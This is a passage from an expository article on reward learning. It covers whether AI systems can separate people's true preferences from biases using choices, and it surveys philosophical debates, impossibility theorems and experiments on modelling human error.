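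Unless people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", consistency requires them to make the same choice in both versions. It doesn't determine which choice, because both options save 200 people on average. A cautious person could take the certain option in both versions, and a bolder person could gamble in both. Someone whose choice changes between versions could become consistent in either way, and the experiment doesn't show which would be closer to what they really want.

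Infante and colleagues make the same point about an experiment with coffee mugs. The experimenters gave some students a mug and asked what price they would sell it back for. They asked other students to choose between a mug and various amounts of money. Both groups would leave with either a mug or cash, but the median value was $7.12 for sellers and $3.12 for choosers. People seem to feel the loss of a mug more strongly than the gain of one. A change in how the question is asked is a poor reason to value a mug more than twice as highly, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

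Suppose one person values the mug at the sellers' median when selling and at the choosers' median when choosing. In either framing, they would rather have the mug than $2, and rather have $10 than the mug. Both preferences count by Bernheim and Rangel's standard. At $5, they would keep the mug as a seller but take the cash as a chooser, so they have no stable preference between the mug and $5 for an adviser to discover. Someone who insists on consistency could say instead that there are two equally good ways to make their choices consistent.

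Conflicts between present and future selves have a similar structure, although they often look like simple failures of willpower. In a study by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to choose something unhealthy, such as a chocolate bar, for the same delivery time if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. Present hunger is a poor guide to what someone should eat next week. But as Infante and colleagues point out, this doesn't make a healthier snack, such as an apple, the rational choice. Someone who has just had lunch may give too little weight to how much they will enjoy the chocolate.

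Sunstein and Thaler's condition of complete self-control seems to settle such cases in favour of the more patient self. Ludwig and colleagues cite a survey in which more than half of Americans aged 60 to 79 wished they had saved more when they were younger. This regret is one-sided evidence for the patient self, because the respondents no longer have to give up anything for those savings. If they had saved more, their younger selves might have complained about the holidays they missed. Some people clearly endorse one side of the conflict, such as a smoker who keeps trying to quit. For others, correcting every error of fact and logic would still leave two points of view, and no neutral one from which to choose between them.

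### The inner rational agent

The objection that Infante and colleagues bring against purification can be set out in five steps:

1. People's choices depend on features of a situation that have no bearing on their interests. In Sunstein and Thaler's standard example, customers in a cafeteria tend to take whichever food is most prominent on the counter.
2. Purifiers treat this as an error, meaning a departure from the latent preference that the customer would act on if they reasoned perfectly.
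3. The latent preference can serve as a standard only if it doesn't also depend on the display. Otherwise the cafeteria's director, who has to arrange the counter somehow, would learn nothing from it.
4. It must also be the customer's own view, because Sunstein and Thaler want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Its consistency therefore can't come from an outside ranking, such as the prices of identical tariffs.
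5. So purifiers must assume that each person could reason their way to a complete and consistent set of preferences if their ordinary psychology didn't interfere.

Infante and colleagues call the supposed reasoner an *inner rational agent*, trapped inside a psychological shell. They object first that psychologists have no account of how it would work. Some psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking, but Infante and colleagues see no reason to assume that the slow kind could produce a full set of preferences alone, as an inner rational agent would have to. Slow thinking evolved later, and its main role may be to help the fast kind with difficult problems.

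They also argue that perfect reasoning wouldn't be enough. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as an ordinary customer, Joe, but unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more enjoyable the cake would be, but he can't work out from this how much enjoyment the extra health is worth. If his reasons don't determine which food to choose, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front, just as Joe does. He could adopt a fixed preference to be consistent, but it would be arbitrary, and the director would learn very little about Joe from it.

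The statistician Leonard Savage went through something like this himself. He had helped to develop expected utility theory, on which a rational person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. But he found that he preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Many people share this pair of preferences, which economists call the Allais paradox. If u is the value of a prize, and the value of nothing is zero, the two preferences require:

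u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2.5 million) + 0.89 u($500,000), and so 0.11 u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2.5 million)

0.10 u($2.5 million) > 0.11 u($500,000)

These can't both be true. Savage rewrote the gambles as draws from 100 lottery tickets and saw that both choices came down to whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He decided he wouldn't, reversed his second preference, and said he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that he could just as well have kept his second preference and reversed the first. Reflection made his preferences consistent but didn't show that he had preferred the safer gamble all along.

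They would accept a weaker kind of purification, which they call *regularisation*. An economist modelling unemployment may assign each job seeker a single home, although some have two and others have none. Similarly, a doctor choosing for an unconscious patient might fit a consistent model to the inconsistent answers the patient gave in an earlier survey. A developer could also describe a reward model as a useful simplification of what the raters chose, but couldn't then claim that it had recovered what the raters really wanted.

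### Consistency without an inner agent

Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, denies that purifiers need the fifth step. Beck relies on *structural rationality*, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, however they arose. If someone intends to buy an apple, and believes that they must go to the market to do so and that going is up to them, they should also intend to go. If they don't, a friend could point this out, and they would become more rational without the work of an inner reasoner.

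On this view, a person's purified preferences are the ones they would have if their attitudes were made consistent with as little change as possible. Beck compares purification to tidying a room. Hausman's example is a woman who cares about her health but sometimes binges on sugar and regrets it afterwards. Replacing her intention to eat cake with an intention to eat fruit would make her attitudes consistent.

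But she would also become consistent if she stopped intending to stay healthy, which is also a single change. Beck accepts that there may often be several equally small changes that would make a person consistent, and proposes choosing among them using common knowledge about what is good for people, such as that health usually makes life go better. This works only if preferences are evidence about a person's welfare and welfare doesn't consist in satisfying them. Some economists dislike that assumption because they want to avoid taking any view of what is good for people.

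Beck would let a cake lover's preferences outweigh common knowledge about health if the cake lover's attitudes were consistent, so the tie-breaker has a limited role. But when it does decide a case, the answer comes from a belief about people in general. Some cases have no such tie-breaker. The person with the two job offers may care about both security and interesting work, and there is no common knowledge about which should take priority.

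### Desires beneath preferences

In a 2020 paper, Thoma argues that purifiers face a dilemma. If latent preferences are real mental states, everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgement, which is hard to believe of someone puzzling over Savage's gambles. If they are only what the person would want in ideal conditions, they may have little to do with the actual person. You might have no wish to read if you already knew everything in every library, but that doesn't show that reading is bad for you now. In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo adds that satisfying the preferences of your perfectly rational self might leave you indifferent or even upset you.

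Thoma avoids this problem by starting from people's desires about particular features of their options, such as pay, security and free time. People combine these desires into an overall preference when they have to choose, and they can do it badly. On this account, a preference is mistaken if it serves the person's own desires poorly. The misread job offer is an example, because the person wanted more money but chose the job that paid less.

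Bias is only one reason why people approve of something that doesn't attract them. Fanciullo distinguishes genuine preferences, which depend only on what attracts or repels us, from behavioural preferences, which include everything that moves us to act. In one of Hausman's examples, Jill would love some wine with dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband she would stay sober. Similarly, loyalty to colleagues might lead someone to approve the case for staying in a job they long to leave. The developer in the opening example would be wrong to attribute that approval to fear of loss.

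In reply, Thoma agrees with the critics that people don't have complete latent preferences, and defends only Bernheim and Rangel's approach, which leaves some pairs of options unranked. A person's desires may determine that one job is better than another when it offers more of everything they want, without determining how much security they should give up for more interesting work.

### Why a demand for precision doesn't create a precise answer

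Purifiers can still argue that rational people ought to have complete and consistent preferences, so it is fair to measure people's welfare as if they did. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, accepts that rational people ought to have such preferences but denies that it is fair to measure welfare as if people had them. One of Thoma's examples is a renter choosing between three flats.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
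|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

The renter compares the flats in pairs and picks the one that is better on more features. D beats C on size and commute, E beats D on size and nature, and C beats E on commute and nature. These preferences form a circle, so a dishonest agent could keep charging the renter a fee to swap one flat for the next.

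No set of rewards can represent this circle, because r(D) would have to be higher than r(C), r(E) higher than r(D), and r(C) higher than r(E). If a developer fitted the standard choice model to an equal number of choices from each pair, the model would give all three flats the same score. It would then predict a 50% chance of either flat being chosen in each comparison, although the renter has a clear preference every time.

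Thoma agrees that the renter has good reason to break the circle. But several consistent rankings would do that, and the renter's desires may not favour any of them. Countries have good reason to make everyone drive on the same side of the road, but that doesn't mean the left was the correct side before anyone chose it. Until the renter settles on a ranking, there may be no fact about which flat is best for them. Even afterwards, if they picked the ranking arbitrarily and their desires are as vague as before, there may still be no precise ranking of how good each flat is for them.

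Treating the answer as precise creates two practical problems. An adviser may "correct" people who aren't acting against their own interests, such as a renter who goes back and forth between two flats without losing anything. The adviser may also substitute its own values where the person has no precise preference. Thoma points out that advocates of nudging tend to assume people really prefer the healthier snack, and that one method of correcting choices between gambles imposes a neutral attitude to risk. A developer who treats all reluctance to take the riskier job as bias would be doing the same. Thoma suggests either leaving some comparisons unranked or saying openly that the ranking relies on something other than what the person wants.

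### Preferences that people construct when asked

Many psychologists think that people often work out their preferences only when someone asks for them. The best-known evidence comes from Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a larger one. Many people chose the safer bet but asked for a higher price to sell the riskier one. People seem to focus on thechance of winning when they choose and on the size of the prize when they set a price. Similarly, people giving feedback could choose one answer in a direct comparison but give the other a higher rating.

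These reversals are strongest when the options are close or hard to compare. Hardly anyone would prefer the smaller of two otherwise identical prizes, whatever the question. So people may still have some settled wants. The evidence fits Thoma's view that they have desires about particular features, and that these don't always combine into one overall ranking.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. Suppose two people both prefer the same flat, one for its short commute and the other for its view. If a new flat has a shorter commute and no view, they will probably disagree about it. An AI system couldn't predict how from their earlier choice alone, but it could make a good guess if it knew their reasons.

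Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that some values can't be put on one scale. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone might prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. A person who was indifferent would move for a small extra payment, but many people wouldn't. A single reward number can't represent this.

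Most researchers in the field don't yet work this way. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. But reasons are an imperfect replacement, because people can misjudge why they chose something, and the reasons they give may be justifications they thought of afterwards. An assistant that learns from stated reasons could pick up new errors along with the extra information.

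### Shortcuts that usually work

Any definition that imagines a person with unlimited time or ability sets a standard that real people would be foolish to aim for. Careful thought takes time and effort, so people may do best with a rough rule that gives a good answer quickly. Gigerenzer has long defended such rules, or *heuristics*, as sensible ways of coping with hard problems. Researchers who take a related approach, *resource rationality*, try to explain apparent biases as efficient uses of limited time and computation. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. Someone who can consider only a few possible outcomes may do well to think about the extreme ones first, even though this makes disasters seem more likely than they are.

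Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour this approach partly because it explains people's mistakes without treating them as random defects. It also changes what counts as an error. Accepting an earlier clinician's diagnosis is often a reasonable shortcut for a busy doctor, since most diagnoses are right, but it can still give the wrong answer for the woman with heart failure. A developer choosing training labels mainly needs to know whether the diagnosis was correct, which is a separate question from whether the doctor was sensible to accept it.

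Some shortcuts also lose their purpose once help is available. A person who can't estimate the odds that a new employer will fail may reasonably avoid the risk by staying in their current job. If a decision aid gives them a good estimate and they then want the new job, they were probably cautious because they lacked that information. If they understand the estimate and still want to stay, the developer has much less reason to call their caution a bias.

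## Why choices alone cannot separate preference from bias

Suppose the person choosing between the steady job and the riskier one has a latent preference, and they decide to stay in the steady job. A developer can't tell from choices alone whether the person really prefers to stay or is just too afraid of losing what they have, even with a record of every choice the person would ever make.

### Planners and rewards

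Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair. The *reward*, R, gives the value to the person of each action in each situation. The *planner*, p, turns rewards into actions, and it includes all of the person's reasoning ability and all of their biases. Together they produce the person's *policy*, π, which is what the person does in every possible situation:

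p(R) = π

The developer can observe the policy π but needs the reward R, and the planner p is also unknown. For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can produce π whatever the reward is. So the developer can't rule out any reward from someone's behaviour alone.

The table shows four pairs that explain why the person stayed in their job.

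| Planner | Reward for staying | Reward for leaving | Better advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Stay |
| Picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Leave |
| Takes 2 points off any risky option, then picks the higher | 0 | 1 | Leave |

The person might want nothing and stay out of habit, want exactly what they chose, or want the opposite of what they chose and plan perversely. Armstrong and Mindermann call these three explanations *degenerate*. Hardly anyone would believe the perverse one, but it fits the choice perfectly. The last row gives the developer's suspicion that the person has an exaggerated fear of loss, which fits the choice as well as the others do.

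The standard choice model has a small version of the same problem, because its predictions depend only on β multiplied by the difference in reward. Reversing the sign of both leaves every prediction unchanged, so a negative β and a higher reward for the right answer fit the labels in the Linda problem just as well. Developers rule out that explanation by assuming that people tend to choose what they prefer. This assumption is sensible, but it comes from experience of people rather than from the labels.

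### Why more observation doesn't help

Watching the person in more situations does resolve some other ambiguities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists infer rewards from sequences of choices. This is difficult partly because people choose actions partly for their later consequences. Someone who goes to the gym may enjoy exercise, or may dislike it and want the health it brings. If exercise is the only way to get healthy, both explanations can predict the same visits.

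This ambiguity has an exact form. If r(s, a) is the true reward for action a in situation s, then the following reward leads to the same behaviour:

r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here s′ is the next situation, E means the average over what might happen next, γ is how much the person values the future compared with the present, and h assigns any number we like to each situation. The extra terms add h when the person arrives in a situation and subtract it when they move on, so they don't change which plan is best. In the gym example, h could be the value of being healthy, which the formula moves from health to the exercise that leads to it.

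If a pill gave the same health benefits, the person who enjoys exercise would keep going to the gym, and the person who exercises only for their health would stop. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching someone in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences can identify their reward, up to a constant. But the proof assumes that the person plans well. Without that assumption, the developer can still say that the person wants whatever they do, with or without the pill. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the developer already knows the person's whole policy, so watching them further would add no information.

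### How bad the advice could be

Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to put a lower limit on the possible damage. The *regret* of a policy is the reward the person would get from the best policy minus the reward they get from this one. Suppose the developer knows nothing about the person's reward. Then whatever policy an assistant follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible:

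max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

In the job example, suppose rewards range from −1 to 1 and the person always follows the assistant's recommendation. The largest possible regret is 2, when the person takes an option worth −1 instead of one worth 1. An assistant that always recommends staying risks this regret, because staying may be worth −1 and leaving 1. Tossing a coin reduces the worst-case expected regret to 1, and the theorem shows that no assistant can do better.

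This is a worst case, and most people aren't perverse planners. The bound shows only that an assistant must assume something about how people plan before its advice can reliably beat a coin toss.

### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

Scientists often have many explanations that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that this principle, Occam's razor, isn't enough here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, or its *Kolmogorov complexity*. The argument has five steps:

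1. Given any planner and reward that fit a policy, a program can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward. This takes one short instruction, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Given the policy, a program can build each degenerate pair with a few more short instructions. For example, "give 1 point to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else" produces the reward of someone who wants exactly what they chose.
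3. So each degenerate pair is almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged and adds very little to the program. So whatever the correct pair is, there is a pair with the opposite reward that is about as simple.
5. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, so a search for the simplest explanation will miss it.

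Steps 1 to 4 are rigorous only for programming languages in which the steps' instructions are short. Someone could invent a language in which the correct pair is the single character "0" and every other pair takes millions of characters. Computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language, so Armstrong and Mindermann rely on the intuition that ordinary languages are reasonable.

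An explanation that is "almost as simple" as another can still be much less probable. A common way to apply Occam's razor is to halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its program. If the double reversal in step 4 takes 10 extra bits, the correct pair starts out 1,024 times as probable as its opposite. But which of the two is longer depends on the programming language. Many optimisation programs minimise by default, and in a language built that way, the planner that picks the lowest reward could be shorter. The developer can't determine from the person's behaviour which language to use.

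Armstrong and Mindermann present step 5 as a conjecture. They point out that a full account of someone's biases would need a lot of detail. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to include facts like this. They add that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that nobody has yet found a simple way to separate preferences from errors.

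These points show that the reasonable pair is complicated, but not that any other pair is simpler. If people's brains contain something like separate goals and reasoning, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain the correct pair, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer.

A similar argument seems to undermine physics, since a "law" that lists everything that happens fits all the data. One difference is that a developer can predict a person's choices perfectly with a degenerate planner-reward pair and still recommend the wrong job. The developer needs the correct division between planner and reward, which perfect predictions don't test.

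Adding running time to the measure of complexity doesn't solve the problem either, because a planner that ignores rewards takes about as long to run as the policy alone. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that developers need *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable planning. People often agree when they judge each other's preferences, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

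### A biased user who looks unbiased

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the developer knows how the world works but not what the person wants. *From Observation to Intervention* deals with the opposite case, in which the observer knows that the user wants success but not how often each option succeeds or whether the user sees the results accurately.

Suppose someone with frequent headaches has two remedies. Remedy A works 50% of the time and remedy B works 20% of the time. A health app records which one they take but not whether it helped. When a remedy works, the user notices 90% of the time (u = 0.9). When it fails, they still believe it worked 30% of the time (v = 0.3). If μ is a remedy's true success rate, the user sees it succeed at this rate:

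uμ + v(1 − μ)

For A, this is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60. For B, it is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.42.

A second user is accurate, and their remedies really do work 60% and 42% of the time. Both users start with the same beliefs and choose by *Thompson sampling*. At each headache, they draw a plausible success rate for each remedy from their current beliefs and take the remedy with the higher draw. Their first choices therefore have the same probabilities. Both users are equally likely to see a given remedy succeed, so their updated beliefs and next choices also have the same probabilities. The same argument applies to every later choice, so each possible sequence of choices has the same probability for both users, however long it is.

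So if the app starts with a 50% probability that the user is biased, that probability will still be 50% after a million headaches. The researchers checked the theorem on simulated users, with up to 800 choices each. Statistical classifiers detected the bias 50% of the time, the same as guessing, and a small language model did no better on sequences of up to 400 choices. Since the users were simulated, these results confirm the mathematics but aren't evidence about how real people misperceive outcomes.

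In this example the bias does limited harm. A still looks better than B, although the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 18, so the user takes longer to find the better remedy. The bias does more harm if the user is more likely to see a success when a remedy fails than when it works. This could happen to someone who believes a medicine must make them feel worse before they get better. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, A seems to work 55% of the time and B 70%. The user will tend to settle on B, and an app that treats this as a well-informed preference will recommend the worse remedy.

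### The confirmation trap

Confirmation bias differs from these fixed error rates because it depends on what the user already believes. In the model, the user always recognises a success. The more confident they are in an option, the more likely they are to see its failures as successes too.

In one simulation, the user initially expected a mediocre option to work two-thirds of the time and recognised only one in nine of its failures. After seven apparent successes in a row, they expected it to work 90% of the time and recognised only one failure in 100. Each apparent success makes the user less likely to recognise the next failure, and this likelihood falls so quickly that they may never recognise one. The researchers call this a *confirmation trap*. They prove that, under certain conditions on the user's starting beliefs, the user has a positive probability of choosing the worse option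 forever and becoming almost certain that it works.

The mediocre option in the simulation actually worked 50% of the time, and the best of the four worked 80% of the time. In 1,824 of 4,000 runs, the user got stuck on the mediocre one. After 1,000 choices, not choosing the best option had lost biased users 17 times as much as unbiased ones, on average. The simulated users started out favouring the mediocre option and doubting the others, so these figures don't estimate how often real people get stuck.

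The proof that choices can't reveal a bias covers only fixed error rates. Nobody has yet shown whether an observer could detect this kind of confirmation bias from choices alone.

### Exposing bias with imposed failures

An observer who can interfere with the outcomes can detect confirmation bias. In the headache example, the app could secretly replace the user's favourite remedy with a dummy pill several times in a row. An unbiased user would notice the failures and switch. A user with strong confirmation bias would think the dummy pills were working and keep taking them. *From Observation to Intervention* proves that for a sufficiently confident and biased user, a long enough run of failures makes the probability of a wrong verdict as small as the observer likes.

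In the main example, the formula in the proof guarantees at most a 10% chance of error after 260 failures. In simulations, 16 failures were enough to classify users correctly 95% of the time when the observer also forced them to keep choosing the same option. When users could switch freely, the test took 27 rounds on average, but unbiased users had only 9.6 failures because they soon switched to another option.

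These figures are for a user who at first recognises about one failure in 3,600. The test also worked on a user who at first recognised one in 12. At one in nine, the version that let users switch didn't reach the target within 600 rounds, although the version with forced choices reached it in 24. Weaker bias is harder to detect because the user recognises some failures and loses confidence, and then behaves more like an unbiased user.

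The test can fail for a bias with fixed error rates. Suppose the headache sufferer sometimes misses a success but never mistakes a failure for one, so v = 0. They see a dummy pill fail every time, just as an accurate user would, so the test doesn't reveal their bias. With v = 0.3, the biased user thinks about three in ten dummy pills worked, while the accurate user sees that none did. The two users' choices should then eventually differ, but the researchers haven't calculated how many failures that would take.

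Sixteen failures could mean 16 untreated headaches, and an unbiased user would gain nothing from them. The researchers say that even this number is far too disruptive for real use and that developers should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend tests with consent, low stakes and real evidence against the user's belief. Such a test would also have to allow for users who stick with an option because they are right about it, and it would detect a bias without correcting it.

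### What else an observer could use

The theorems are less discouraging for a developer who can observe more than users' choices. If the health app recorded whether each headache went away, it could compare those outcomes with the user's behaviour. In the simulations, an observer who saw the outcomes gradually learned which users were biased.

The app could also ask the user how often remedy A works. If the user says 60% and the records show 50%, that would suggest an error of perception. *Errors in Learning from Others' Choices* (2021) reports laboratory experiments in which measuring participants' beliefs helped to distinguish between different kinds of error. But answering a question is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies. The perverse planner in the table could also say the opposite of what it wants. Asking helps only if the developer assumes that people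 usually try to tell the truth, which is much easier to accept than most theories of bias.

The time people take to choose can also provide information about their preferences. *Time will tell* (2018) develops a method that relies on people choosing faster when their preference is stronger. If someone quickly chooses tea over water but takes longer to choose coffee over water, they probably prefer tea to coffee, even if nobody has seen them choose between the two. Response times help with noisy choices, but they may mislead when the error is consistent. For example, a physician could choose "asthma" quickly because of anchoring.

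Sometimes the developer already knows what people want and can use their choices to work out what they believe. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and colleagues of the directions in which professional tennis players serve. It is safe to assume that a player wants to win the game. By fixing that reward and restricting the form the players' beliefs could take, the researchers could estimate from the serves how players thought each direction affected their chances of winning.

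Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. They imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls her opponent Bob's bet. She may want the money and think her cards will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and infer from his confidence that he has an even better hand. These goals are opposites, but either could explain the call. If we could see that Alice was working out the odds from her cards and calling because she expected to win, we would know that she wanted the money. To see this in her brain, however, we would first have to know which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

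### Why uncertain decisions can reveal more

A developer who knows how someone makes decisions can learn a lot from their choices. It might seem that uncertainty would make this harder, but Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that it can help. Their main example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the cost the doctor assigns to treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the cost of failing to treat someone who is. If q is the probability of a heart attack, then:

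- treating has an expected cost of c(1 − q)
- not treating has an expected cost of (1 − c)q

Treating has a lower expected loss than not treating when the patient's risk, q, is greater than c. So a doctor who treats patients with a 12% risk but not those with an 8% risk must have a c between 0.08 and 0.12. If c is 0.1, the doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

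Easy cases reveal nothing about c. If every patient either certainly was or certainly wasn't having a heart attack, all doctors would treat the first group and not the second, whatever they thought about the two kinds of mistake. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can learn c precisely from such decisions. When there are enough uncertain cases, the number of decisions that guarantees an estimate within ε of c, with probability at least 1 − δ, is:

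m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

Here p_c measures how common it is for a patient's risk to be close to c. If patients' risks were spread evenly from 0 to 1, p_c would be 1, and 185 decisions would be enough to estimate c to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. If patients near the threshold were a tenth as common, the same estimate would take about 1,850 decisions.

The method can also work for a doctor who makes poor decisions, as long as the developer knows in what way. Suppose the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. The developer can calculate each patient's risk from those two measurements and then find the risk at which the doctor starts treating. A developer who doesn't know which measurements the doctor uses may have to infer them at the same time. Laidlaw and Russell show that this is still possible under an extra technical condition, but that the number of decisions needed for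 a more precise estimate grows faster than when the measurements are known. In some cases that don't meet the condition, c is impossible to identify.

All these results assume that the developer knows the true risks and that the doctor minimises expected cost within their limits. If the doctor misjudges the risks, the original problem returns. A doctor with c = 0.1 who believes every risk is half its true size will start treating patients at a true risk of 20%. They will make the same decisions as an accurate doctor with c = 0.2, who minds unnecessary treatment more. The developer would have to correct the first doctor's estimates but respect the second doctor's priorities, and can't tell from the treatment records which doctor they are dealing with.

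A modest assumption about what people care about can sometimes separate the two explanations. In the study of veterans' emergency departments, doctors tested for blood clots less often when the nurse's note mentioned heart failure. A note about heart failure is no reason to care less about missing a clot. If we assume the doctors' priorities stayed the same and the patients were otherwise similar, the note must have changed how likely the doctors thought a clot was. These assumptions identify the direction of the error but not its size. Estimating the size would require a specific model of how anchoring works. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) warns that even with such a model, a few observed actions often fit more than one set of preferences.

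## Building a model of human error into reward learning

Choices alone don't show whether someone wants what they chose or chose it in error, so a developer has to assume something about how people make mistakes. One approach is to assume a specific error, such as a false belief or a weakness for immediate rewards, and then work out which preferences would lead someone with that error to make the recorded choices.

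### How the method works

The method has three steps:

1. List the rewards and errors that the person might have, and give each combination a starting probability.
2. Calculate how likely the observed choices are under each combination.
3. Multiply the two numbers for each combination, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.

This is Bayes' rule:

P(reward, error | choices) ∝ P(choices | reward, error) × P(reward, error)

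In *What Do You Want Me To Do?*, Gong (2022) imagines a waterproof robot that delivers packages on a campus. A user who wrongly thinks rain will damage the robot wants it to stay under cover on wet days. The robot may learn that covered routes are better and keep using them on sunny days.

A made-up example shows how the method could avoid this. Suppose the open route is faster. A user who wants speed values it 2 points more than the covered route, and a user who likes covered routes values it 2 points less. Either user may also believe that rain damages the robot, which lowers the open route's value by 4 points on wet days. The four combinations of preference and belief start out equally likely, and β = 1. The developer sees the user choose the covered route in rain and the open route in sunshine.

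| What the user wants | Belief about rain | Chance of choosing covered in rain | Chance of choosing open in sunshine | Probability after both choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Harmless | 12% | 88% | 9.5% |
| Speed | Harmful | 88% | 88% | 70.2% |
| Cover | Harmless | 88% | 12% | 9.5% |
| Cover | Harmful | 99.8% | 12% | 10.8% |

The probability that the user wants speed is now about 80%. If the developer had assumed that users know the robot is waterproof, only the two "harmless" rows would be left. The choices are equally likely under both, so the probability would still be 50%. The developer can use the two choices to distinguish what the user wants from what the user mistakenly believes, because the false belief affects a choice only when it rains.

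This doesn't refute the impossibility theorems, because the developer has left the perverse explanations off the list and may have left off the correct one too. A user who chose the covered route in rain to keep the packages dry would make the same choices as one who was wrong about the robot, so the method would treat the first user's good reason as an error.

### Temptation on the way to lunch

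In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman applied the method to false beliefs and temptation together. In one example, Alice takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian cafe but turns off on the way and eats at a doughnut shop. An identical doughnut shop is slightly closer to where she started, so her route is inefficient whichever food she wanted.

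Temptation could explain Alice's behavior. Under *hyperbolic discounting*, people multiply the value of a reward d steps in the future by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures their impatience. If k = 1 and each step is a day, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44. So someone may plan to wait for the $110 and then take the $100 when day 30 arrives. Similarly, Alice plans to eat at the cafe and doesn't foresee that the doughnuts will tempt her once they are close. Another character, Beth, foresees this and takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the doughnut shop.

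From Alice's route, the method infers that either her choices are very random or she gave in to temptation. If she gave in, she must value the cafe more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them. Beth's detour could also mean that she wanted noodles and didn't know the noodle shop on that route was closed.

The method can infer that someone prefers the option they choose less often. Over three lunches, one character went to the doughnut shop twice and the cafe once. The method gave a 59% probability that they preferred the cafe. A version that did not model temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the cafe visit as random.

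Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same routes. When 120 participants knew that the character had accurate information and had chosen the cafe before, they rated temptation as the best explanation. A different group, without this background, wrote their own explanations and favoured false beliefs and ordinary preferences. The method ranked the explanations much as people did. But only 54% of the 50 people who saw the three lunches thought the character preferred the cafe. The reported margin of error was 7 percentage points, so they may have been evenly split.

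Agreement with human judges is a limited test because the characters were fictional and had no real preferences to recover. The method also defines Alice's preference as what she would choose without discounting, which assumes that her patient choices reflect what she really wants.

### False beliefs in feedback

False beliefs are a clearer case than temptation because what the user wants is separate from the mistake. A user who wants an undamaged robot has no reason to defend a false belief about what damages it. The developer can also check the belief against the facts without first deciding what is good for the user.

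Gong tested this with videos of a robot fetching coffee. The robot could carry an umbrella in the rain, but this might make it spill the coffee. Some participants saw a humanoid robot and others saw a wheeled one. The humanoid was less likely to spill, but the participants who saw it rated a spill as more likely than the wheeled-robot group did (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale). They also said they cared more about the robot getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). A method that inferred beliefs and rewards together from participants' ratings of the videos also found that the humanoid group cared more about this, while a version that assumed accurate beliefs found the opposite. Each group had only 12 valid responses, and Gong acknowledges that more than one combination of belief and reward may still fit the data.

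*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, by Shaheen, West and Zhang, reports a larger experiment that directly tested whether beliefs change feedback. In this randomised trial, 211 people helped a cartoon elf plan routes to a cookie without falling off cliffs. The researchers randomly assigned participants to maps with dry grass or maps with ice and snow. They then told a random half of the participants that the ground was stable and cliff edges were safe, and the other half that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. The goal stayed the same, and participants never saw the elf carry out a plan, so they couldn't learn from the results.

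Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a path next to a cliff. They then gave three types of feedback:

- **Comparisons.** They chose the better of two routes.
- **Corrections.** They dragged points on a planned route to change it.
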